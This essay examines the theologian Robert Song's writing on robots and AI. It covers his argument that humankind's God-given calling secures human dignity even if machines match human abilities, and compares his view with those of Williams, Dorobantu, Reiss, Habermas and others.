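# Robert Song on AI, Robots and Human Dignity

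## Song's work and the Christian ideas behind it

Robert Song is Professor of Theological Ethics at Durham University. Theological ethics is the study of how people ought to live in the light of what Christians believe about God and the world. Most of Song's work concerns medicine, genetics and the human body, but in 2020 and 2021 he published two book chapters on robots and artificial intelligence (AI). In the second, he discusses the old Christian belief that human beings have a special place in creation because God made them in his own image. Song argues that this belief would still hold even if engineers built a machine that reasoned, spoke and responded emotionally as people do. He sees a greater danger in naturalist materialism, the view that only the physical world exists and that everything about human beings can be explained physically.

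### From liberalism to genetics

Song's first degree was in ancient history and philosophy. His doctorate, on theological approaches to liberal political thought, became his first book, *Christianity and Liberal Society* (1997). In it he discusses three twentieth-century Christian thinkers: the American Reinhold Niebuhr on the liberal belief in historical progress, the French Catholic Jacques Maritain on political pluralism, and the Canadian George Grant on the threat that technology poses to basic liberal values. He concludes that Christians should support liberalism, but critically.

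Grant's subject is the one Song kept pursuing. In his profile, Song writes that the book already tied some kinds of liberal theory to "technological modes of thought". He does not explain the connection there, but his next book, *Human Genetics: Fabricating the Future* (2002), suggests what it might be. In it he argues that cultural aspirations to "perfection" and absolute choice lie behind genetic screening, cloning and "designer babies". A liberal theorist who puts individual choice first and an engineer who treats nature as raw material could well share such aspirations.

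Song did not conclude that Christians should reject the technology. The reviewer for the CBC Network (2006), an American bioethics organisation, called his position "neither technophobic nor technoutopian" and noted his impatience with ethicists who rush out a response to each new breakthrough. Another reviewer compared *Christianity and Liberal Society* with a book by the sociologist Robert Wuthnow, who looks for Christian answers in churches and soup kitchens. The reviewer observed that Song thinks the problems of modern society are "fundamentally intellectual" and goes to theologians for help, which is also true of his later work.

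He moved on from genetics to human enhancement and posthumanism, a loose name for the idea that technology is changing what a human being is, or soon will. His main project in this area is a book on cosmetic surgery, provisionally titled *Heavenly Bodies*. He says he chose the subject because debate about posthuman enhancement is "still largely speculative", whereas surgeons have long altered healthy bodies and anyone can study how people respond.

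### A history of ideas about the body

On the same profile, Song says his overriding concern is to place particular questions, such as the status of the embryo or the genetic modification of animals, within a longer history of Western attitudes to the body. He begins that history in the seventeenth century, when European thinkers rejected Aristotelian and theological ways of understanding nature. For Aristotle and the medieval theologians who followed him, a living body had purposes of its own, and understanding an eye meant knowing what it was for. The new science explained bodies as matter in motion. On that view, a body has no purpose that a doctor or engineer must respect, so its owner, or someone else, decides what it is for.

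Song gives three reasons for going so far back. First, without that history, bioethics (the ethics of medicine and the life sciences) breaks up into unconnected "issues", one for each invention. Second, the two dominant schools of modern ethics developed after the seventeenth century, and Song thinks both took over some of that period's assumptions and therefore miss things about the body. These schools are the Kantians, who judge actions by duties that bind every rational being, and the utilitarians, who judge them by their effect on overall welfare. Third, the history brings out "implicitly religious commitments" in projects that most people regard as secular. Song called a 2003 chapter "The Human Genome Project as Soteriological Project". Soteriology is the Christian doctrine of salvation, so the title presents the mapping of human DNA as an attempt to save humanity.

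This kind of argument is limited, because the origin of a hope does not show whether it is true or false. Scientists may have inherited their hopes from religion and still produce good treatments. Song seems to allow for this. He calls the historical work the background to "a more specifically normative theological approach", which starts from the church as the body of Christ. He needs theology to judge whether people should want a technology, since the history explains only why they do.

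He approaches AI in the same way. At the start of *Robots, AI and human uniqueness* (2021), he sets aside the familiar worries about jobs, prejudice, privacy and hostile superintelligence. He suggests that people are unnerved by "the very idea of AI and what it represents for human identity".

### The two chapters on robots

The earlier chapter is Song's *Desiring machines: The sexbot paradox* (2020), on robots built for sex. T&T Clark published it online on 25 June 2020, on pages 77 to 92 of *Love, Technology and Theology*, edited by Scott Midson. Midson and his contributors ask whether technologies, which people design to meet their own desires, are at odds with love. Song's chapter opens the part called "Love and Bodies", according to the table of contents reproduced by the bookseller Books Express. Anne Foerst's chapter on loving robots is in the preceding part, on love and non-humans.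 Midson presumably chose this arrangement, but it fits Song's long interest in the body. Durham submitted *Desiring machines* to the UK's 2021 national assessment of university research, under theology and religious studies.

The later chapter, "Robots, AI and human uniqueness: learning what not to fear", was written for a different sort of reader. It is chapter 7 (pages 107 to 120) of Wyatt and Williams (2021), *The Robot Will See You Now*, a 256-page paperback from the Christian publisher SPCK. The book begins with cultural and historical analysis and ends with chapters on work, health care, art, surveillance and sex technology. Song's chapter is in the theological part in between, after one by Stephen Williams on what a person is. Andrew Graystone, who wrote the chapter on sex technology, later completed a Durham doctorate under Song. In his thesis, *Losing Touch* (Graystone, 2025), he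 asks whether there is a theological difference between the touch of a someone and the touch of a something.

The editors of the 2021 volume, Wyatt and Williams, both took part in a research project at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, according to the publisher's notes on them. John Wyatt, an emeritus professor of ethics and perinatology at University College London, led the project with Peter Robinson, a Cambridge computer scientist who wrote the volume's technical introduction. The Faraday Institute's *Research Project No.14* gives the project's title as "Human identity in an age of nearly-human machines". It was one of six research projects in a three-year programme on human flourishing. According to Wyatt, Singler and Robinson in *Human identity in an age of machines*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the programme.

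The researchers set out to test the hypothesis that more frequent and intense dealings with intelligent machines are changing how the public and scholars understand human identity. They planned small group discussions and interviews with people from computing, philosophy, theology, neuroscience and other fields. Their proposal, which the University of Cambridge hosts as *Human identity in an age of machines*, includes the questions of what AI means for the belief that human beings are in the image of God, and how far machines that simulate human speech and behaviour reinforce a materialist idea of the person. Song's chapter addresses both questions. The researchers also asked what happens to vulnerable people, including children and the elderly, if assistive robots come to seem like real companions.

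The Faraday Institute recommended the volume as accessible to non-specialists. However, David Owen (2022), reviewing it in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, observed that the contributors assume a reader who knows Christian vocabulary and sympathises with basic Christian beliefs. Song can therefore start from Genesis and from Christ without first arguing for either. A reader who accepts neither may agree that a conclusion follows from his premises but still have no reason to believe it.

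Steven Croft (2021) made a harder criticism in a review of *The Robot Will See You Now* for the *Church Times*. Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a member of a House of Lords committee on AI, had once lain awake worrying about conscious machines but had come to worry more about the unregulated AI already in use. He thought the first two parts of the book were a good introduction but "a bit speculative and arm's-length", and found the real substance in the third. Song had made a similar complaint about the posthumanism debate, and had turned to cosmetic surgery as a subject to get away from it. The complaint has less force against Song's 2021 chapter than it might seem, because he asks what Christians would have to give up if human-level machines arrived, and the answer does not depend on when they arrive. Croft also wrote more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had held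 a long conversation with a machine.

### The image of God

In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes humankind "in his image" and gives it dominion over the other creatures. The Bible says little more about what the image is. Still, for most of Christian history this passage has been the main basis for the belief that human beings stand apart from the rest of creation. Song adds the incarnation as a second basis, because the flesh God took on in Jesus was human.

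Genesis does not define the image of God, so theologians have proposed their own definitions. In *The Image of God and Human Uniqueness*, Burdett (2015) sorts these into three main readings. The oldest and most influential is the substantive reading, which identifies the image with some capacity that human beings have in themselves, usually reason. Early Christian writers adopted Aristotle's description of man as the rational animal and concluded that people resemble God in their intellect. Others have named language, free will or self-awareness.

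Capable machines challenge this reading most, since beings other than humans may have the same capacities. Biologists had already raised problems for it, because apes have learned some sign language and magpies have passed the mirror test, in which an animal shows self-awareness by noticing a mark on its own body. Burdett replies that human capacities remain so far superior that the difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind. That reply may work for animals, but it would not help against a machine whose abilities equalled ours. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes his shock when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Go masters often explain their moves by saying that they felt right or looked beautiful, and he had thought that kind of intuition was part of what makes people human.

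On the functional reading, the image of God is a task. Kings in ancient Egypt and Mesopotamia represented a god to their subjects and ruled on the god's behalf, and many biblical scholars think the writer of Genesis extended that role to everyone. A farmer who looks after the soil for later generations would be carrying out this task. Burdett considers this reading "largely unscathed" by AI. Robots may help to look after the old and the sick, but only because people assign them the work, whereas God gave humankind responsibility for the whole of creation. Dorobantu is less confident, because a superintelligent machine that governed the world better than people do might then be the better image of God. He thinks governing better would not be difficult, given industrial farming and global warming. He responds by enlarging the task. Following the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae,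 he describes it as a priestly one, in which human beings raise the world towards God as well as managing it.

They differ on whether people bear the image because they perform the task well or because God gave it to them. A machine that performed the task better would be a rival on the first view, but on the second it could do everything a steward does and still not hold the office. Song himself uses the term "calling" for what God gave to humankind in Genesis and renewed in Christ, and he says that human beings can never lose it.

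The relational reading has its roots in twentieth-century thinkers such as Karl Barth, Emil Brunner and the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber. On this reading, the image of God is a relationship, first of all with God, who addresses human beings and expects an answer, most plainly in prayer. Some theologians also include relationships between people. A machine that people confided in, and that seemed to understand them, would put the image in doubt if it consisted in an ability to form relationships, and Dorobantu can imagine "deep spiritual conversations with our robotic companions". But if the image consists in God's having spoken to humankind, skill at conversation does not bring a machine any closer to it.

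Burdett also describes a dynamic reading, in which Christ alone is the full image of God and other people grow into that image over time. The readings can overlap. For example, a theologian may hold that God called human beings to care for creation, placed them in relationships for that purpose and gave them the abilities they would need.

### Uniqueness, dignity and moral status

Human uniqueness is the claim that something sets human beings apart from everything else in creation. It is a comparison, so a single counterexample would refute it, whether found by a biologist or built by an engineer. Human dignity is the worth that every human being has and that others must respect. It does not depend on comparison, so human beings would have no less of it if another kind of being turned out to have the same worth, just as parents do not value their first child less when a second arrives.

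Song writes that Christians have nothing to fear from AI, "at least with regard to human uniqueness and identity". A few lines later he says the more serious threat is to "human dignity and personhood", and he blames it on the philosophy behind AI. These claims need separate support. If God gave a machine the same calling as human beings, humans would no longer be unique, but their dignity would be untouched. People could also come to regard one another as mere mechanisms, and behave accordingly, even if nobody had built an intelligent machine. For a Christian, the people treated this way would keep their worth, although others had stopped respecting it.

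Moral status is a wider notion than human dignity. A being has moral status if its interests or its worth count for its own sake. Most people think a dog has some, since cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog and not only its owner. Burdett insists that a special human relationship with God takes no dignity away from other creatures. Song appears to take a similar view, since he subtitled a 2013 chapter on genetically modified animals "Recognizing an Appropriate Dignity". So a machine might lack the human calling and still have moral status, for instance if it could suffer. A machine might also match human beings at every intellectual task and have no experiences at all. In that case, its intelligence alone would not show that anyone could wrong it.

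## Whether human-level machines would threaten human uniqueness

According to Song, human beings would keep their calling even if machines became conscious and nobody could tell a robot from a person. His reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. God gave humankind a calling in Genesis.
2. Christ fulfils and renews that calling.
3. Human beings can never lose it.
4. The special status of human beings rests on this calling, and not on capacities such as reason or feeling. (Song implies this premise without stating it.)
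5. So machines that matched every human capacity would leave human status as it was.

The most important premise, which is unstated, is that human status does not rest even partly on being the cleverest creature on earth. If it did, people could keep their calling and still lose status. In the premise's favour, a reviewer on NetGalley, a site that offers advance copies of books, mentions that if people's only claim to high worth is their minds, AI will soon threaten that claim too. This gives Christians a motive for wanting the premise to be true, but it is not evidence that it is.

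Angels provide a better argument. Jonathan Barlow, a historian of theology, points out in the Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* that angels can reason, speak and learn from experience, yet God became a human being and not an angel. A brilliant machine would be new in many ways, but Christians have long believed in other creatures with powerful minds, and few have thought that angels threatened human dignity.

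A critic might reply that humankind forfeited its calling long ago by carrying it out so badly. Genesis 9 offers Song some support. After the first disobedience and the flood, God forbids murder because he made humankind in his image, so the writer evidently thought the image had survived. Song adds that Christ has fulfilled the calling, presumably meaning that it no longer depends on how well everyone else carries it out. A Jewish reader could leave out the premise about Christ and still reach the conclusion, given some other reason to think God does not take the calling back.

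Song declined to rest his case on the simpler argument that nobody will ever build a human-level machine, though in 2021 he thought it "undoubtedly true" that "formidable engineering problems" stood in the way. This was wise, because that argument gets weaker whenever engineers solve one of the problems. In May 2026 the Californian company Figure AI held a package-sorting contest between an intern, Aimé Gérard, and one of its humanoid robots. Barlow reports that Gérard sorted 12,924 packages in ten hours, only 192 more than the robot, and finished with blisters. Sorting packages is a modest skill, but so narrow a win would give little support to anyone who had rested human uniqueness on manual work.

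### Two test cases

Suppose a nurse has worked on a hospital ward for ten years. She is skilled and funny, she sits with the dying, and then an X-ray shows that she is a robot. If status depends on capacities, the discovery changes nothing important, since she can still do everything she could do before. On Song's argument, nothing changes for her patients and colleagues, who have the calling God gave to humankind. But the nurse is not human, so Genesis gives no reason to think she shares that calling.

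The case also exposes a gap in the argument, because Song needs a way to decide who belongs to humankind without relying on capacities. Descent is the obvious candidate, since human beings have human parents and Jesus had a human mother. That rule excludes a robot made of steel and silicon, but engineers have begun to work with living material. Reiss (2023), in *Is It Possible That Robots Will Not One Day Become Persons?*, describes robots that move using animal muscle, and "xenobots", machines less than a millimetre across that researchers made from frog embryo stem cells. If someone built the nurse's body from human cells, it would be hard to say whether she had human ancestors.

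Suppose that one of the nurse's patients is a woman with a profound cognitive impairment. She has never spoken or made a plan, and she may not recognise herself in a mirror. The robot outperforms her on every test, so a theory that ranks beings by their capacities must rank the robot above her. Reiss, a professor of science education at University College London, acknowledges the problem. Many philosophers define a person as a being with some self-awareness, rationality and moral awareness, which seems to exclude new-born babies, people with advanced dementia and even people who are asleep. Some defenders of the definition accept some of these exclusions. Others appeal to identity over time, so that someone asleep or with dementia still counts because of who they have been, but this does not help a woman who has never had these capacities.

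On Song's argument, the status of a person with profound cognitive impairment is as secure as anyone else's, because she belongs to the humankind that God called. Her case makes his position look much more attractive than a theory based on capacities. Song has worked on disability before. According to Durham University, he wrote the conclusion, "Fragility and Grace", to a 2007 book on theology, disability and genetics, and supervised Anthony Kaniaru's doctoral thesis on what profound cognitive impairment means for Christian ideas of the human being.

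Still, "calling" is an awkward word to use of someone who can neither hear nor answer a call. If having the calling meant carrying it out, neither the woman nor any baby would have it. A defender of Song could compare her to an infant who inherits a farm and owns it even though trustees do the work. Genesis also addresses humankind as a whole, so other people can carry out the calling alongside her, partly by looking after her.

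The same woman helps Song to answer the complaint that his argument can persuade only believers. The complaint is partly correct, since Song wrote for readers who share his beliefs, but he also says that human-like machines "should be disconcerting for those without religious faith". His argument gives non-believers no reason to believe in God, but those who think that this woman matters as much as her surgeon also need a basis for that equality other than intelligence. They may say that she matters because she is one of us, but they then have to explain why belonging to a species should matter so much.

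### Whether God could call a machine

Song's argument could defend human dignity even if machines shared the human calling, but to defend human uniqueness he must also assume that God has not given machines that calling and never will. According to the NetGalley reviewer, Stephen Williams argues in the preceding chapter that a vocation is inherently personal and that an AI cannot appropriate it. Even if a machine could not take the human calling for itself, God could still give it one.

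The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised a similar possibility in 1950. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", he considered the objection that machines cannot think because thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to human beings and not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this objection limits God's power. God could give a soul to an elephant, perhaps after improving its brain, and could do the same for a machine. The engineers would no more usurp God's role than parents do when they have a child, because they would only be preparing a home for a soul that God creates. Turing admitted that theological arguments did not much impress him, so he probably meant only to answer his opponents in their own terms. His reply works equally well against Song's further premise, because God would also be free to give a machine a calling.

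The best response available to Song is the incarnation, which he calls "surely reason to believe" that humans have an exclusive status. Barlow develops the thought from the Letter to the Hebrews, which says Christ came to help the descendants of Abraham and not the angels. He thinks humans are suited to union with God as no other creature is, much as Eve was suited to Adam.

But the incarnation shows Christians what God has done, without ruling out that he will call others. Most Christians believe that God has already widened a calling once, by bringing other nations into the promises he had made to Israel, and Paul insists in his Letter to the Romans that God did not reject Israel by doing so. God could likewise call a machine without rejecting humankind, so Song's argument protects human dignity better than it protects the human uniqueness in his title.

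It would be very hard to tell whether God had called a machine. Reiss describes a clockwork monk from about 1550, which Philip II of Spain commissioned in thanks for his son's recovery. It moves in a circle, beats its breast, raises a cross to its lips and mouths silent prayers. A modern chatbot can write new prayers to suit the occasion, but that would not show that God had called it either. Until Christians have some other sign, they can reasonably go on believing that God gave this calling to humankind alone.

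### Vulnerability and consciousness

Other theologians look for something that machines lack. Dorobantu expects that AI may reach the human level without becoming humanlike. Even a conscious robot would have different senses, different access to its own memories and a different experience of time. It would also be almost impossible to kill, because its owners could keep copies on several computers. Dorobantu thinks that people form deep relationships because they are mortal, need one another and can hurt one another. For him, people resemble God when they are loving and vulnerable, as Christ was on the cross, rather than when they are clever. This account is kinder to the woman with the cognitive impairment than any account based on reason, because people are vulnerable without needing any particular ability.

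However, an engineer could remove much of the contrast by building a robot with one fragile body and no backup. Dorobantu also doubts that a being which decides everything by "cold calculations of optimal outcomes" would take the risks that love involves. That description does not seem to fit the language models that companies have since built from human writing. Barlow credits the recent ones with an "uncanny theory of mind", meaning they are good at working out what someone else thinks. Unlike Song's case, Dorobantu's depends on how machines turn out. But Dorobantu says more about what the calling involves. He describes it as a continuing relationship of love between people and God, and warns against treating it as a one-off appointment. Song could adopt that description, as long as he did not make human status depend on how well anyone loves.

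Vinay Samuel, an Indian theologian who helped found the Oxford Centre for Mission Studies, distinguishes human beings from machines by consciousness. In a paper for the Evangelical Fellowship of India on 16 October 2026, he argued that AI cannot become conscious in the way human beings are, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. Song's argument does not depend on this claim, since he supposes that machines might be conscious and still finds no threat to human status.

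Dorobantu thinks it unwise to say that machines will never become selves. Nobody has a convincing theory of how matter gives rise to experience, and he argues that appealing to a soul mostly raises the same questions again. He answers the common objection that a computer only follows its program, and so cannot be conscious or free, by arguing that a brain is also a kind of machine as far as natural science can tell, though he does not necessarily share that view. These are good reasons to doubt the claim that machines will never become selves, but they are not evidence that any machine is conscious.

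Barlow sees some use in proofs that AI lacks consciousness or reason, but thinks Christians who concentrate on them have started in the wrong place. He expects useful, impressive robots to sway people more than philosophy does. Those who base human dignity on such a proof will have to defend it again with each new model. For Song, human dignity would be just as safe if Samuel were wrong about consciousness, though that would change whether people could wrong a machine.

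### Moral status without the image of God

Song's argument gives human beings a status that does not depend on their capacities, but it leaves open what people owe to everything else. Three of his earlier chapters are about beings whose standing is uncertain or lower than an adult human's, and their titles indicate his approach. The first, from 2003, is about embryos, and its title states the principle that anyone willing to kill what may, for all they know, be a person is willing to kill a person. The second, from 2009, is "Humanity, Divinity and Interspecies Embryos". Scientists can make an interspecies embryo by putting the nucleus of a human cell into an animal's egg. The word "Divinity" suggests that Song looked for an answer in Christ, who Christians believe has both a divine and a human nature. The third, from 2013, is about transgenic animals, which carry genes from another species.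 The "appropriate dignity" in its subtitle is presumably one that suits the kind of creature, less than a human being's but still real.

Song was writing about embryos and animals, so any conclusion about machines is an inference. The principle about embryos resembles the familiar rule that a hunter who shoots into a rustling bush, without knowing whether a deer or a child is behind it, has done wrong even if it was a deer. By the same reasoning, a company that deleted a machine that might be a person would be willing to delete a person.

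Applied strictly, the principle might forbid deleting any advanced AI system, which seems too much. A human embryo belongs to a kind of being that normally grows up to talk and love, so the doubt is about when a person begins, whereas people doubt whether a machine could ever be a person. That doubt may call for less caution, just as a hunter in an empty desert need not hold fire at every bush. Under a more sensible version, makers would have to take more care as evidence grew that a machine had experiences. They might begin by avoiding whatever could be painful to it and by storing a copy instead of erasing it.

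Transgenic animals are in one way a closer comparison, because people make them for a purpose. In the 1980s, scientists at Harvard engineered a mouse to develop cancer. The mouse can still suffer, so their purpose does not settle how they may treat it. Similarly, the fact that a company built a robot to clean floors would not show that the robot has no moral status. But a mouse also has a good of its own, such as eating, sleeping and raising its young, which it would have outside the laboratory too. A robot that experiences nothing has only the purposes people gave it, and it is hard to see what could be good or bad for the robot itself. The appropriate dignity of a machine would therefore depend heavily on consciousness, even though human dignity, for Song, does not.

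Reiss goes further: he thinks some robots will probably become persons. He points out that evolution produced persons from lifeless matter without any intention behind it, whereas engineers work deliberately and have huge resources. He also observes that people have often defined persons too narrowly. In the 1920s Canada's Supreme Court decided that women were not "persons" under part of the constitution, and Britain's Privy Council overruled it in 1929.

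The argument from evolution shows at most that robot persons are possible. Evolution took about 3.7 billion years, and nobody knows which features of the result would have to be copied to produce awareness. The Canadian case is weaker support, because the judges were interpreting a law, and everyone knew that women could think and feel, while it is disputed whether a robot does.

Reiss also imagines hyperintelligent aliens who colonise the earth and decide that human beings do not deserve moral consideration, because they think only members of their own species can be persons. This is a good objection to the view that only humans can be persons, but not to Song's claim that all human beings have a special status. Christians, who believe in a personal God, can hardly restrict the word "person" to humans.

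Reiss and Song disagree more sharply about degrees of personhood. Reiss finds it easier to believe that personhood comes gradually, both in evolution and in each child. For his purposes, it matters little whether a human being becomes a person at birth or at the age of three or four. Under the principle in Song's 2003 title, it matters a great deal, because anyone who guesses wrongly may kill a person. If Reiss is right about robots, their makers will probably spend a long time unable to say whether a particular machine has become a person.

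Some people will treat robots as worth protecting before anyone has settled whether robots have moral status. Reiss retells the story of a soldier who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot that the enemy had knocked out. The soldier was clearly risking a human life, whatever the robot's moral status.

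## Materialism and the wish to escape human limits

Song thinks Christians should worry less about clever machines than about the view of human beings that many people bring to building them. He observes that people often take AI to presuppose naturalist materialism, the view that only the physical world exists and so a human being is just a complicated arrangement of matter. This is a lower view of human beings than the Christian one, even when its holders never say so, which is presumably why Song calls the downgrading "implicit". It also makes human-like AI seem plausible, because if one arrangement of matter can think and love, engineers should be able to make another. If they succeed, a materialist who thought human beings were special because of their minds loses the reason for thinking so, whereas a Christian can still appeal to the calling.

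The NetGalley reviewer ends a summary of Song's chapter by contrasting the "upgrading of robots" with the "downgrading of human beings" and treating the downgrading as the greater danger. The words about downgrading are Song's, from the opening of the chapter, but those about upgrading do not appear there. The reviewer doesn't say who is being quoted, so the contrast may be a paraphrase, though it fits Song's position.

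### Whether AI needs materialism

Blaise Pascal, a devout Catholic, built one of the first calculating machines in the 1640s. He remarked that it came closer to thought than anything animals do, but that nothing about it suggested a will. He could build it without believing that he was a machine himself. Likewise, an engineer can train a program to translate Portuguese without holding any view about the soul.

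Stephen Williams, who edited the 2021 volume with John Wyatt, finds much of the intellectual background to AI in Pascal's century. In his *Scottish Bulletin of Evangelical Theology* article *Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls that John Locke frightened orthodox Christians by asking whether God could give matter the power of thought. If God could, a thinking machine would not be evidence against God. René Descartes held that the mind is immaterial, which seems to rule out AI, but he explained the body so thoroughly as a machine that his critics could not see why he exempted the mind. Williams thinks that Descartes, despite his sincere belief in the soul, did as much as any modern philosopher to encourage the "machine-mindedness" behind AI.

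These cases show that AI's success is poor evidence for materialism. They do not refute Song, who says only that people often think AI presupposes materialism. The Faraday researchers had asked whether machines that imitate people reinforce a materialist idea of the person. Perhaps they do, but anyone persuaded in that way has made a mistake, and Christians can point it out without criticizing the machines.

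### Whether materialism lowers human beings

*How Should Christians Respond to Transhumanism?* (2025), from the American blog Juicy Ecumenism, reports a talk in which a speaker named Bentz objected that the historian Yuval Noah Harari denies the existence of an immaterial soul and regards people as "hackable animals". That sounds like the downgrading Song has in mind. However, Harari has often used the phrase to warn that governments and companies may soon know enough about people's bodies and brains to manipulate them, which suggests he thinks people deserve better.

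What a thing is made of does not settle what it is worth. Pain hurts just as much if it is nothing more than nerve cells firing. Materialism therefore does not imply that human beings have little worth, but it removes one explanation of their worth, so a materialist who believes in human dignity has to find another. This is the more defensible version of Song's second step. It leaves him objecting that materialists have not supplied that explanation, which they might still do.

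Some Christians are physicalists about human beings. The American philosopher Nancey Murphy, for example, holds that people are wholly physical and have no separate soul, yet can know God and hope for resurrection. In Williams's summary, Song holds that human dignity consists in our not being "mere matter". If this means that people have an immaterial part, Song disagrees with Murphy. But it could also mean that God has purposes for people which physics does not describe, and she could accept that. The second meaning fits better with Song's argument from calling, since God could call a creature made entirely of matter, and in Genesis he forms the first man from dust. If so, the harm in naturalist materialism comes from its naturalism, which denies that there is a God who calls people.

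### Secular grounds for dignity

The best-known secular account of dignity comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nothing can replace a being with dignity, whereas a thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal value. Kant gave this standing to beings that can act on moral reasons. In *The Human Genome Project as a case study*, the South African theologian Johan Buitendag (2005) says that two contributors to a 2003 volume on the human genome take up Kant's account. He says it bases dignity on the potential for morality, whether or not a person has realised that potential. This includes babies, but it does not obviously include a woman whose cognitive impairment means she will never reason about what to do.

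Recent writers on AI have looked for something special about humans that machines do not threaten. Williams discusses Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, who believe that AI has ended the supremacy of human reason. They were impressed by AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone and made moves no human would consider, and by an AI search for antibiotics that identified molecular features people had missed. They suggest giving human dignity and autonomy the central place that reason once had, but do not develop the idea. The physicist Max Tegmark suggests that our species should rename itself *Homo sentiens*, the feeling human, because *Homo sapiens*, the wise one, has become embarrassing.

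The Christian reply to secular accounts that base human dignity on a capacity is that they become vulnerable once machines acquire that capacity. But if autonomy gives a being dignity and a robot becomes autonomous, the robot has dignity too, and human beings have as much as before. The chess champion Garry Kasparov said he was playing the computer Deep Blue to "help defend our dignity", but human dignity does not seem to have suffered when he lost to it in 1997. The reply defeats only those who base human worth on being the best at something, or on being the only ones who can do it.

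Sentience is a safer basis for human worth than reason, because a machine may beat every human at chess and feel nothing. But mice feel too, so although sentience can explain why it is wrong to hurt a human being, it gives no reason to rank a human being above a mouse. Tegmark would need something further if he wanted such a reason. It is also suspicious to move from reason to feeling just when machines get good at reasoning. If robots began to feel, the same writers might change the basis again, and they would seem to have been choosing it to suit their conclusion. So Song is right that human-like machines should disconcert people without religious faith, provided they believe in a special human worth and base it on a capacity. People who never believed in a special human worth have much less reason to be disconcerted.

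### Williams and Pope Leo on dignity

Williams accepts Song's criticism of naturalism but not the conclusion that Christians can defend human dignity without defending human uniqueness. In his view, the image of God in Genesis is what is unique about humankind. If Christians call that special standing "dignity", then dignity must include uniqueness. He locates the image in humankind's capacity for a religious relationship with God, which includes moral agency, and he says AI neither has nor could have this capacity.

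Williams calls the capacity generic, meaning that God made humankind as a whole for this relationship and relates to individuals in different ways. This avoids the problem of the woman with the impairment, which the word "capacity" might otherwise seem to bring back. Used this way, "capacity" serves much the same purpose as "calling" does for Song. It also does not imply that uniqueness adds to dignity, since people would have no less dignity if they shared it with other beings.

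Williams gives three reasons why AI could not have this relationship with God. People have no idea how to engineer it, they do not control whom God relates to, and they cannot write a machine into the shared religious history of humankind. All three are limits on what people can do. Williams also asks whether God might choose to relate to a machine in something like the way he relates to us, but his answer is mostly about consciousness, on which he thinks Christians need not take a position. He then repeats that no machine could relate to God as a human being does.

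His diagnosis of what is wrong with AI is in one way better than Song's. He says AI rests on the belief that human beings are not essentially religious, and that an intelligence without religion lacks nothing it should have. Someone can believe this without being a materialist, so his diagnosis would also apply to an engineer who believed in immaterial minds but thought God had nothing to do with them.

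Pope Leo XIV has since made the subject a matter of Catholic teaching in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026 (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026), the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers in the new industrial economy. Leo XIV evidently wanted readers to see AI as a social question as well as a philosophical one. The *Catechism*, which gives the Church's settled account of dignity, bases it on creation in the image of God, as Song does in his own way, but also teaches that God directly creates each person's soul. A Catholic who follows the *Catechism* therefore has to reject physicalism about human beings, even in Murphy's Christian form, whereas Song's argument from calling does not require that.

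### Habermas and the limits of secular argument

Song had already asked how well a secular thinker could defend human nature against technology. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas opposed genetic enhancement in *The Future of Human Nature*. He argued that a woman whose parents had chosen her genes to give her musical talent might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life. She could argue with her parents about piano lessons and give them up, but she could not challenge their genetic choice in the same way. His argument drew on his theory of communicative action, in which people justify their rules by reaching agreement in free and equal discussion.

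In *Knowing There Is No God, Still We Should Not Play God?* (2006), Song observes that Habermas reaches conclusions close to those of many Christian writers. Like Habermas, he rejects "liberal eugenics", the view that parents should be free to choose their children's genes. But he thinks Habermas cannot justify the two distinctions this rejection depends on. One is between the natural and the artificial, and the other is between changing a child's genes and changing the child's surroundings. A defender of liberal eugenics will ask why parents may start a child on the violin at three but may not alter a gene, when the child has consented to neither. Habermas can answer that the child may later reject the violin, though some effects of upbringing are as hard to undo as a genetic change.

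Song traces the weakness to a poor account of nature and the body, which he says Habermas shares with the liberal eugenicists. He presumably means that a theory built on discussion gives little account of the body a person has before learning to speak. Song instead offers an "alternative narration" of the distinctions, based on the goodness of creation and the body of Christ. "Narration" is a modest word, suggesting a story that makes sense of the distinctions but may not move a reader who does not believe it. Belief in a good creation also does not settle hard cases. A vaccine, for example, alters a body that God made, yet few Christians object.

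Habermas was an unusually receptive opponent. According to *Habermas and Ratzinger on the Future of Religion*, he gave a speech in October 2001 in which he warned against a "derailing secularization" and said that common sense should draw on religion as well as science. He then discussed the image of God in Genesis and argued that one need not be a believer to see what is wrong with one human being designing another. If he is right, secular critics of technology could use some of what Song wants to say about creation without sharing his faith.

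### Technology as salvation

Transhumanists want to go far beyond choosing a child's genes. A joint British and German defence study, which Williams quotes, defines transhumanism as the belief that humankind should end ageing as a cause of death and merge people with machines. Its planners had ethical doubts about augmenting soldiers but reasoned that other nations would do it anyway. Their reasoning is a good example of the "hectoring necessities" Song had complained of in *Human Genetics*, which make people feel a technology must go ahead.

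Genealogies of Modernity's *The Heaven of the Transhumanists* quotes the philosopher Max More, who looks forward to posthuman beings free from "disease, aging, and inevitable death". The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects mortality to be "in our own hands". In *The techno-theological eschatology of posthuman speculative science*, DeLashmutt argues that Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the physicist Frank Tipler all treat information technology as a possible remedy for the finitude of humans and even of the cosmos.

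Song made a similar diagnosis of the mapping of human DNA in *The Human Genome Project as Soteriological Project* (2003). Buitendag's review of the book containing the chapter gives some idea of how such a reading works. Many scientists ranked the achievement above splitting the atom or landing on the moon. Buitendag sees behind the project the seventeenth-century ambition to make man "lord and master" of nature. People with that ambition must save themselves by using knowledge to remove pain and death as far as possible, so medicine takes on "soteriological dimensions". Buitendag does not name Song in that passage, but the word "soteriological" and the reference to the seventeenth century suggest that the argument is Song's.

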